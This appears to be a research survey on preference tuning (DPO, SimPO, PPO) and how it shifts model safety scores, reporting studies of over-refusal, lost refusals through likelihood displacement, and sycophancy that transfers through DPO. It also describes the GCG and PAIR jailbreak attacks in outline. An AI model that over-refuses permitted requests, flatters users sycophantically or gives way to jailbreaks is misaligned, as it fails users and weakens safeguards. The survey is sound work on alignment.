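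These runs used a simple optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). The adaptive optimizers common in language-model training partly correct for small gradients, so with them the problem appears only at very low values of beta. Within the usual range, raising beta mainly limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

The best beta also depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier DPO results in which raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large quality gap. SimPO's target gamma was even more sensitive in the paper's own runs on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where lowering it from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap pairs and hardly changed it on high-gap ones.

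Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used DPO to train Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of beta and learning rate. They rated the results on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart, so the best should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model with a lower rating than it had before DPO.

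No single combination of settings was best for everything. On the same 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for the chat benchmarks was one fifth of the best rate for the benchmarks scored without a judge. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of nine combinations for one preference dataset was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback. This is a serious problem for comparisons of preference datasets that use the same settings throughout, as both of the main ones did. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed, so the order of close results is uncertain.

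Developers can't choose good settings by lowest loss alone. The DPO loss depends on beta multiplied by the gap, so two runs can have almost the same loss while one model has drifted several times as far as the other. In the Qwen3 experiments, the combination with the lowest loss on held-out pairs never scored close to the best on the benchmarks. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with Mistral 7B. The training curves for different values of beta looked alike, but a beta of 0.01 scored much higher on MT-Bench than the other values, some of which fell below the SFT model's score.

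Settings matter less on some narrow tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing beta or the learning rate made only a modest difference to how well a model judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The model had already gone through nine passes of SFT on the task, which left DPO with less to change.

### Under-tuned baselines

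*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice in which researchers search for the best settings for their own method but leave the older method at its defaults. The difference in settings can make a method look better even when it is identical to the one it is compared with. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPO at its best settings beats DPO at its worst settings 84.5% of the time, though real comparisons are rarely this lopsided.

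One study searched the settings of DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, which divides DPO's log-ratios by the length of the answer, on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model. At their best settings, all three methods had average reward-model scores within 0.05 points of one another, with DPO at 1.6. In direct comparisons, DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. When each method used settings that were better than three quarters of those tried, DPO's share fell to 44.3%. Many of the DPO runs never improved on the SFT model.

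Someone who can do only a few training runs might therefore get better results from SimPO or LN-DPO, even though DPO's best result is nearly as good. But the results for typical settings depend on which settings the researchers tried. They varied beta from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a fiftyfold range, and only from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Their lowest learning rate was also twice the one Ivison and colleagues chose for DPO.

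A fair comparison has to tune the settings of every method, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did when they found a smaller lead for SimPO. Even then, one method may get more attempts than another, and so more chances of a lucky high score. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tuned its baselines in two stages, and the first stage tried seven settings for DPO and twelve for SimPO.

Several researchers have tried to make the settings matter less. Kruzhilov rescales the DPO loss so that beta no longer directly changes the size of the updates. Fan and colleagues replace SimPO's beta and gamma with a single setting, which a developer can choose before training from the gaps between answers. Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, adjusts gamma separately for each pair but still needs a sensible beta. It won 49.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons on Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. They report tuning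 every baseline extensively, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, IPO and SimPO on the Mistral base model are identical to those in the original SimPO paper, so that part of the comparison may not be independent.

A simpler remedy is to try many settings briefly on the model the developer wants to tune. In the Qwen3 experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing the top-ranked combination at that point gave the best final result, while reusing the best combination from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst.

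### Length of training

The best time to stop PPO training depends on the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B for three passes through the UltraFeedback prompts, using the 70B reward model. IFEval peaked after half a pass and GSM8K after one, and both then declined. AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, while MMLU hardly changed. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while the model got worse at mathematics and at following exact instructions.

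In PPO with the 13B reward model, the lowest beta similarly gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but reduced the GSM8K score and the overall average. As with DPO, part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain may come from matching the preferences of its judge, GPT-4. The 70B reward model allowed a lower beta, and the researchers used 0.0325 with it instead of 0.05.

When the model wrote answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but some updates used answers from a slightly outdated version of the model. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, a loss as large as the gain from the 70B reward model.

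## Safety scores under different preference data

Most general-purpose preference datasets barely change a model's safety score, but votes from Chatbot Arena can lower it greatly. When Ivison and colleagues tuned Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 datasets, 12 of them changed the score by at most 2.3 points. The two collections of Arena votes lowered it by 24.5 and 33.7 points.

| Dataset | Safety score | Change |
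|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 after SFT) | 91.8 | – |
| HH-RLHF | 93.1 | +1.3 |
| Nectar | 93.1 | +1.3 |
| StackExchange | 92.6 | +0.8 |
| HelpSteer | 92.5 | +0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | 92.1 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| PRM800k | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| Capybara | 91.5 | −0.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 90.7 | −1.1 |
| Orca Pairs | 90.5 | −1.3 |
| SHP-2 | 90.4 | −1.4 |
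| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 89.5 | −2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | −24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 58.1 | −33.7 |

The safety score averages two tests, ToxiGen for toxic text and XSTest for refusals. Tülu 2's XSTest F1 score before preference tuning was 85.3, which implies that only about 2% of its ToxiGen continuations were toxic. The combined score could therefore fall much further than it could rise.

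A preference dataset can leave a model's safety score unchanged without teaching safety. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored only 52.2 on RewardBench's safety questions, where random guessing would score about 50. Yet PPO with that reward model left Tülu 2's safety score at 91.8. The UltraFeedback pairs probably have too little to do with safety to change what the model learned about it during SFT.

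### Toxic answers or fewer refusals

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena voters generally prefer more toxic answers, but the scores would also fall if voters just disliked refusals. A model that stops refusing loses points on XSTest, and it also loses points on ToxiGen if it agrees to continue hateful text.

The combined score can't distinguish the two explanations. A score of 58.1 could mean that ToxiGen results stayed the same while the model refused only about 10% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones. It could also mean that refusals stayed the same while about 69% of the ToxiGen continuations became toxic.

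Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time (voters can also declare a tie). Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

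Technical refusals have nothing to do with toxicity, so their low win rate shows that voters dislike not getting an answer. Voters were also more tolerant of ethical refusals when the prompt was clearly harmful, such as one involving something illegal. If they mainly wanted toxic content, they would presumably have voted against those refusals most. Ethical refusals still did worse than technical ones, perhaps because some voters resented being lectured or wanted the content the model withheld.

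Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the preferences in seven datasets without choosing candidates in advance. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred over another of the same length. In the Arena data, refusing the request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and avoiding sexual or intimate content lowered it by 14.

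The result for sexual content gives some support to Ivison and colleagues' explanation, although ToxiGen measures hateful text rather than sexual text. Refusals had more than twice the effect of sexual content and appeared in 16% of the pairs, compared with 9%. In HH-RLHF the preference was reversed, and answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than answers that refused. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the model on conflicting preferences about when to refuse.

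Movva and colleagues then relabelled the harmful Arena examples that they had used the preference against refusals to find. This improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. RewardBench 2 tests reward models, so it is uncertain how much of a chat model's lost safety the new labels would restore.

These studies of votes only show correlations, but a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found consistent results. Participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%.

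Some evidence goes against the refusal explanation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the feedback users give during ordinary chatbot conversations, using two datasets. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one and under 1% in the other, and they were about as common before positive feedback as before negative feedback. But Arena voters see a refusal next to another model's answer, which makes the refusal easier to reject.

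Dislike of refusals is therefore the better supported explanation, with a preference for forbidden content as a smaller factor. To test this directly, one could remove the pairs that contain refusals, tune Tülu 2 again on the rest, and report ToxiGen and XSTest scores separately.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that model judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users do, but found no such difference for technical refusals. This may help explain why datasets with GPT-4 labels, such as UltraFeedback, lowered safety scores so little. Human labels don't necessarily lower safety scores, though. HH-RLHF has human labels and tied for the highest safety score, and AlpacaFarm scored slightly higher with human labels than with GPT-4 labels.

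The prompts may matter as well. Ivison and colleagues tested several parts of UltraFeedback separately. GPT-4 had labelled all of them, but the part with prompts from people's ChatGPT conversations gave the lowest safety score, 87.5.

### HH-RLHF on untuned models

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that several safety scores got worse after training on HH-RLHF, which looks harmless in the Tülu 2 results. The study used more kinds of safety tests than Tülu 2 did. Its base models were Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first used SFT to make each model imitate the chosen answers in about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models at every stage.

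The stereotype test measured how often the models agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements. The moral judgement test described 983 wrong actions, such as looking at another student's exam, and measured how often the models failed to call them wrong. In the privacy test, the models were given personal information, told that it was private, and then asked for it. The toxicity test used the most toxic of five continuations of a sentence, and the truthfulness test was a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA.

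| Measure | Total change | Effect of SFT | Effect of PPO or DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | +150% | Most of the rise | Small |
| Wrong actions not recognised | −31% | Initial fall | Further fall |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | −25% | Most of the fall | Small |
| Privacy leaks | +12% | Small | Most of the rise |
| Toxicity | Negligible | Slight rise | Slight fall |

The percentages are relative changes averaged over the four models and both algorithms. For example, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO, an average drop of about 17 points, or 31% of the starting value.

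Only some of these changes come from preference tuning in the strict sense. Stereotyping and truthfulness worsened the most, mainly during SFT, when the models learned to copy the chosen answers. The stages can work against each other on toxicity. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones, so SFT taught the models to imitate some toxic answers, while PPO and DPO taught them to prefer the chosen answers, which were flagged less often.

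The smaller effects of DPO may be partly due to a low learning rate. For the two largest models, Li and colleagues used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, one twenty-fifth of the rate used for Tülu 2.

The improvement in moral judgement is also less certain than it looks. Every action in that test was wrong, so "yes, it is wrong" was always the right answer. In the stereotype test, "yes, I agree" was always the prejudiced answer. A model that had only become more inclined to say yes would therefore do better on the moral test and worse on the stereotype test, as these models did. Li and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF made the models more agreeable, but they use this to explain only the stereotype result. Adding harmless actions to the moral test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

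### Why TruthfulQA rises in one study and falls in the other

Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 65.6 with DPO on HH-RLHF, but Li and colleagues report a 25% drop with the same dataset. Most of this conflict comes from differences in the training stages. The drop happened mainly during SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen answers, a step that Ivison and colleagues did not use. Tülu 2 had already learned to answer questions from other examples, and DPO then taught it only the difference between HH-RLHF's chosen and rejected answers. Experiments by Geng and colleagues showed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if copying the better one would make it worse.

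The starting models differ too. Tülu 2 was larger and had already been through extensive SFT, while the Pythia models and Llama-7B were base models. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so it learns how to behave as one from the first answers it is trained on.

Different test formats may explain some of the remaining gap. Ivison and colleagues let the model answer in its own words. Li and colleagues listed four or five answers and asked the model to repeat the correct one, so a true answer worded differently could get no credit. Before any tuning, Pythia-1.4B did not repeat any of the options on 8.2% of questions, while Llama-7B always repeated one. Li and colleagues don't report these figures for the tuned models, which may have become more conversational and so less likely to repeat an option.

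The multiple-choice format probably isn't the main cause. Djuhera and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version, and all five of their datasets raised the scores of both Llama and Qwen. But HH-RLHF was not among the five, and the two multiple-choice procedures may not be equivalent.

Even for Tülu 2, the gain from HH-RLHF was much smaller with fewer pairs, and smaller still when PPO replaced DPO. Neither study varied the starting model, the training stage and the test format one at a time, so exactly how much each contributed is unknown.

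### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model can become safer on harmful prompts by refusing more often, but it may then refuse harmless ones too. XSTest's F1 score is meant to detect both errors. If $h$ is the number of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, $m$ the number of unsafe prompts that it answers, and $f$ the number of safe prompts that it refuses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m + f}$$

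Suppose one model refuses 160 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 10 of the 250 safe ones. Its F1 score is 320/370, or 86.5%. A second model refuses 190 unsafe prompts and 50 safe ones, for a score of 380/440, or 86.4%. The scores are almost identical, but the first model answers four times as many unsafe prompts as the second, which refuses five times as many safe ones. A model that refused everything would still score 61.5%.

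Averaging F1 with ToxiGen penalizes over-refusal even less. A model that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would produce no toxic continuations, so its combined safety score would be about 81. The models tuned on Arena votes scored far lower, at 67.3 and 58.1.

### Adding more safety data

Developers can add preference pairs about harmful requests to make a model safer, but too many can damage its general ability. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B that already followed instructions. The training data combined about 260,000 general examples with either 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples.

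The table's safety columns show the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmless. BeaverTails and WildChat are public datasets, while Bal-Safe consists of 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app. General ability is the average of 12 tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

| Model | Safety examples | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before DPO | 95.4 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 67.3 |
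| Llama 3 8B | 20,000 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60,000 | 99.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | Before DPO | 93.0 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20,000 | 95.3 | 84.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60,000 | 98.2 | 90.5 | 76.6 | 71.0 |

The first 20,000 examples made both models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. Adding another 40,000 raised the Bal-Safe score by less than 7 points and lowered general ability by about 8 points. The amount of ability lost for each gain in safety is therefore not fixed.

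Tan and colleagues conclude that the models trained on the most safety data had become "over safe" and refused too much. They don't report refusal rates on harmless prompts, so the evidence is indirect. Qwen's scores weakly support the conclusion, because all 12 general scores fell by between 9% and 12%. A model that refused about a tenth of all questions, or failed to answer them in a usable form, would show that pattern. Llama's scores fell much less evenly, by 2% on one science test and 24% on Big-Bench Hard.

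Safety scores also depend on how a safe answer is defined. The guidelines in *Equilibrate RLHF* forbid a model to discuss certain politically sensitive events. In one example, someone uses a racial slur to describe a drug user and asks how to stay safe from him, and the approved response is a refusal. Other developers might count that refusal as a failure to help, so a higher safety score here can partly reflect more over-refusal.

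Choosing the safety examples more carefully avoided most of the loss. Tan and colleagues distinguished prompts with explicitly forbidden content from prompts with harmful intentions but no forbidden words. About 3,000 examples were enough for harmful intentions, while the score on forbidden content kept rising as they added data. They settled on 10,000 examples of forbidden content, 3,000 of harmful intentions and 1,000 that combined both.

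With ordinary DPO, these 14,000 examples brought Qwen2 7B's safety score on real-world harmful prompts to 75.3, close to its Bal-Safe score with 60,000 examples, while its general average stayed at 80.3. A modified DPO loss, which trains only on the parts of each answer that a reward signal marks as important, raised the safety score to 90.2. In this case, the mix of examples preserved general ability, and the modified loss provided most of the extra safety.

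### Opposite changes within safety

Safety tests can also give conflicting results. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels. Half of the prompts were safe and half were unsafe, and the chosen answer to every unsafe prompt was safe.

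The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. StrongReject contains direct harmful requests. GCG adds a string of characters that an automated search has found to weaken a model's defences. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until one version works or the attempts run out. The first four scores are the percentages of risky prompts that got a safe response. For XSTest, this includes only the unsafe prompts. HHH tests whether a model recognises helpful, honest and harmless answers.

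| Training | StrongReject | XSTest, unsafe | GCG | PAIR | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 47.1 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 32.0 | 94.6 |
| DPO | 70.3 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 88.7 |
| SafeDPO | 72.2 | 81.5 | 46.7 | 78.0 | 88.2 |
| SimPO | 61.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 92.3 |
| B-DPO | 73.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 90.5 |

The average of the four safety scores can hide a large drop on one of them. Ordinary DPO raised the average from 57.8 to 71.6, but resistance to GCG fell by 11.7 points. SafeDPO, a variant designed for safety, reached a similar average of 69.6 but lost 30 points on GCG. SimPO lowered the average by only 2.3 points, but it raised the StrongReject score by 14 points and lowered the PAIR score by 20. The PAIR test has only 50 prompts, but a 20-point drop still means that ten more attacks succeeded.

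The pattern also varied by model. On Vicuna 7B, DPO improved all four safety scores, with GCG rising by 15.2 points. On Qwen2 7B, it raised the StrongReject and PAIR scores but slightly lowered XSTest and GCG. Geng and colleagues found a similar split, in which refusal scores held steady but resistance to jailbreaks fell.

Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to pairs in which the prompt makes one answer much easier for the model to predict than the other. They split the training data in half by the size of this imbalance. Mistral scored 1.3 points better on StrongReject and 4 points better on XSTest after training on the more balanced half.

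B-DPO (balanced DPO) keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to whichever answer the prompt makes more predictable. If the measure of predictability is twice as high for the chosen answer as for the rejected one, the default setting gives the chosen answer a weight of about 0.52 and the rejected one about 1.48, instead of 1 each. On all three models, B-DPO improved all four safety scores, and GSM8K scores stayed within 2 points of their starting values. Since the experiment left out XSTest's 250 safe prompts, some of the improvement could come from refusing harmless requests.

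## Why preference tuning can make a model less safe

DPO can undo some of the safety that a model gained from SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, across its training stages. SFT cut the model's share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, from 39.0% to 3.0%. On AILuminate, another safety test, the share fell from 35.4% to 4.8%. DPO then raised the unsafe share, and after the last stage of reinforcement learning it was 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on AILuminate. A second version of the model, trained to reason before replying, also became less safe during DPO.

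Those measurements don't identify a cause, but controlled experiments, mostly on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, suggest three possible causes: the preference pairs may not resemble the model's own answers, the model may learn a surface cue instead of safety, or training may make harmful answers more likely even though the pairs don't contain any.

### Pairs that don't resemble the model's own answers

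If a model would almost never write either answer in a pair, DPO can change their relative probabilities with little effect on the answers the model does write. In a toy experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the data.

They then tested DPO on SafeRLHF, whose answer pairs are labeled separately for helpfulness and safety. As the preferred answer, they chose the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Evaluation models released with SafeRLHF scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to a model from the dataset's developers, which scores zero.

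| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| More SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
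| DPO on fresh pairs, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, starting from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO made the Alpaca model safer, but almost half of its answers were still unsafe. PPO made nearly all of them safe from the same starting point. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker result to the mismatch between Alpaca's answers and those in SafeRLHF. Further SFT on safe SafeRLHF answers before DPO raised the final safety rate by 16.4 points. But that SFT also teaches safety directly, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from a closer match.

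DPO improves safety more when the preference pairs come from the model's own answers. The model with the extra SFT wrote new answers, and a reward model labelled them. One round of DPO on these pairs gave a safety rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for DPO on the dataset's pairs. Part of the gain may come from using the reward model's labels instead of the dataset's. After four rounds, the model was as safe as the one trained with PPO but still much less helpful.

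One kind of filtering also made the model less helpful. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, the chosen answer is unsafe too, and removing these pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs with two safe answers raised the safety rate by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by 5.3, to slightly below its level before DPO. The helpfulness label had decided which answer was chosen only in these safe pairs, so the remaining pairs rewarded only safety.

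Later work supports the idea that general task scores depend partly on whether the tuned model wrote the answers in its preference data. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on preference pairs made from its own answers, which improved its scores in 10 of 14 settings. When a different, smaller model wrote the answers, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative.

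Preference pairs made from a model's own answers don't guarantee safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO, one of them using the model's own answers. The training measurements looked good, but the model complied with harmful requests as often as before. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the best source of answers depends on how far tuning has progressed.

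### Learning a surface cue

If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, every pair rewards the first model's style as well as safety. The style may be easier to learn than safety.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of answers for preference pairs on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on general and safety examples, then with DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o. In the first two columns of results, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the last two, the chosen answer always came from GPT-4o or a larger model, and the rejected answer always came from the model being tuned.

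| Model | Own answers only | Answers from 11 models | Original SafeRLHF pairs | GPT-4o over own | Larger model over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 22% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 35% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 66% | 68% |

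All six models were safest after training on their own answers. Using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones raised the attack success rate by 29 to 49 points. Repeating the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF gave the same pattern.

Those two columns differ in more than the source of the answers, because no reward model checked whether GPT-4o's answer was safer. When a reward model chose from the answers of all 11 models, the gap to self-written pairs was only 2 to 15 points, so the lack of a check may explain much of the damage. Wang and colleagues also give no attack success rates from before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst datasets made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

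Average scores on five general benchmarks differed by at most one point between models trained on self-written pairs and models trained on pairs with GPT-4o's answers. These scores came from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't show whether the less safe models kept their general abilities. The averages also hid larger differences on individual tests. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained on pairs with GPT-4o's answers, it scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA and 6 points lower on MMLU than when it was trained on self-written pairs.

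The training loss provides some evidence that the model used a surface cue. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but declined slowly with self-written pairs. When a pair's DPO loss reaches 0.01, its weight in the gradient is only about 2% of its initial value. Once a model can distinguish the answers by style, it therefore learns almost nothing more from the pair, even if it has learned nothing about safety.

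Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the tuned model's almost perfectly, but when the tuned model wrote both answers, the scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty telling the answers apart. They suggest that a model can learn very easy pairs from style alone, while the answers in very hard pairs may differ too little in safety.

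They couldn't find the cue. In a test that paired SafeRLHF's chosen answers with the tuned model's own, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. The cue could be a combination of features, or the explanation could be wrong.

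The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. After training on its own answers, Llama-2-7B had a rate of 66% according to a search for stock refusal phrases, but 10% according to GPT-4o. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it had rates of 64% and 53%, possibly because the search missed refusals that the model put in its own words. GPT-4o's judgements are also open to question, since it gave the most harmful rating to a reply that only described what a hacking script should do and contained no code.

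Two-model pairs can also pass on traits the developer didn't intend to teach. In half of the pairs for OLMo 3's DPO stage, the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed with users sycophantically. Training on only the other half of the pairs, which a GPT model had judged, caused a smaller increase. Geng and colleagues' pairs, which also used one model for the chosen answers and another for the rejected ones, lowered resistance to jailbreaks.

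### Probability that moves to a third answer

The DPO loss depends on the gap $\log\rho_c - \log\rho_r$, so the loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. Some other answer must then become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answer.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous request, two of which are refusals. The training pair ranks refusal A above refusal B, and beta is 0.1.

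| Answer | Before DPO | Without displacement | With displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 30% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 10% | 78% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The gap is 5 in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. A developer watching only the loss couldn't tell whether the model refuses nine times in ten or usually complies.

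Razin and colleagues explain how this can happen when each answer is a single word. A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each word it can output. DPO pushes the model's internal state along the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the difference may point towards a completely different word.

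In a simplified case, each word has one number: −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it by −1 − (−1.5), or 0.5. Each word's score changes by that push times its number, which is −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and 0.5 for "Yes". "No" falls less than "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises. A separate part of the update raises the chosen word directly, so displacement occurs only when the effect of similarity is stronger.

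Real models behaved this way after DPO on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the words that gained most. Displacement was harmless in other cases. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to "yes" with different capitalisation or spacing.

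The main safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every SORRY-Bench prompt in the training set. Razin and colleagues marked a refusal as better than any other answer, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were refusals or neither was. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

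DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. This training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. IPO also made the chosen answers less likely and lowered refusal rates.

The result also limits what one can conclude from *More is Less*, because these pairs were entirely self-written. A model's own answers are useful for safety training only if the chosen answer is safer than the rejected one.

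### Choosing more distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues' remedy is to remove pairs whose answers look too similar to the model. They measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors for the tokens in the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the double bars again denote length. If $H_c$ is (3, 1) and $H_r$ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If $H_r$ is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11, so that pair is much less likely to cause displacement.

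The score correctly predicted which groups of UltraFeedback pairs would make their chosen answers less likely, while counting differences in the text did not. Because long rejected answers tend to have high scores, the safety experiment used a version of the score corrected for length. Training with DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but refusal rates dropped again with more than that.

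Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely, to the DPO loss also prevented the drop in refusals. It increased refusals less than filtering did, even though it was better at preventing displacement. The log-probability of Llama's chosen answers rose by 28.6 with the SFT term, but fell by 27.7 with filtering and by 48.1 under ordinary DPO. A falling probability for the chosen answer is therefore a warning sign, but the harm depends on which answers become more likely instead.

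The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either group alone lowered refusal rates. This matches Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO produced safer models when pairs of two unsafe or two safe answers were left out. More recently, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that safety training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,406 clearly contrasting pairs worked better than training it on the larger set they came from.

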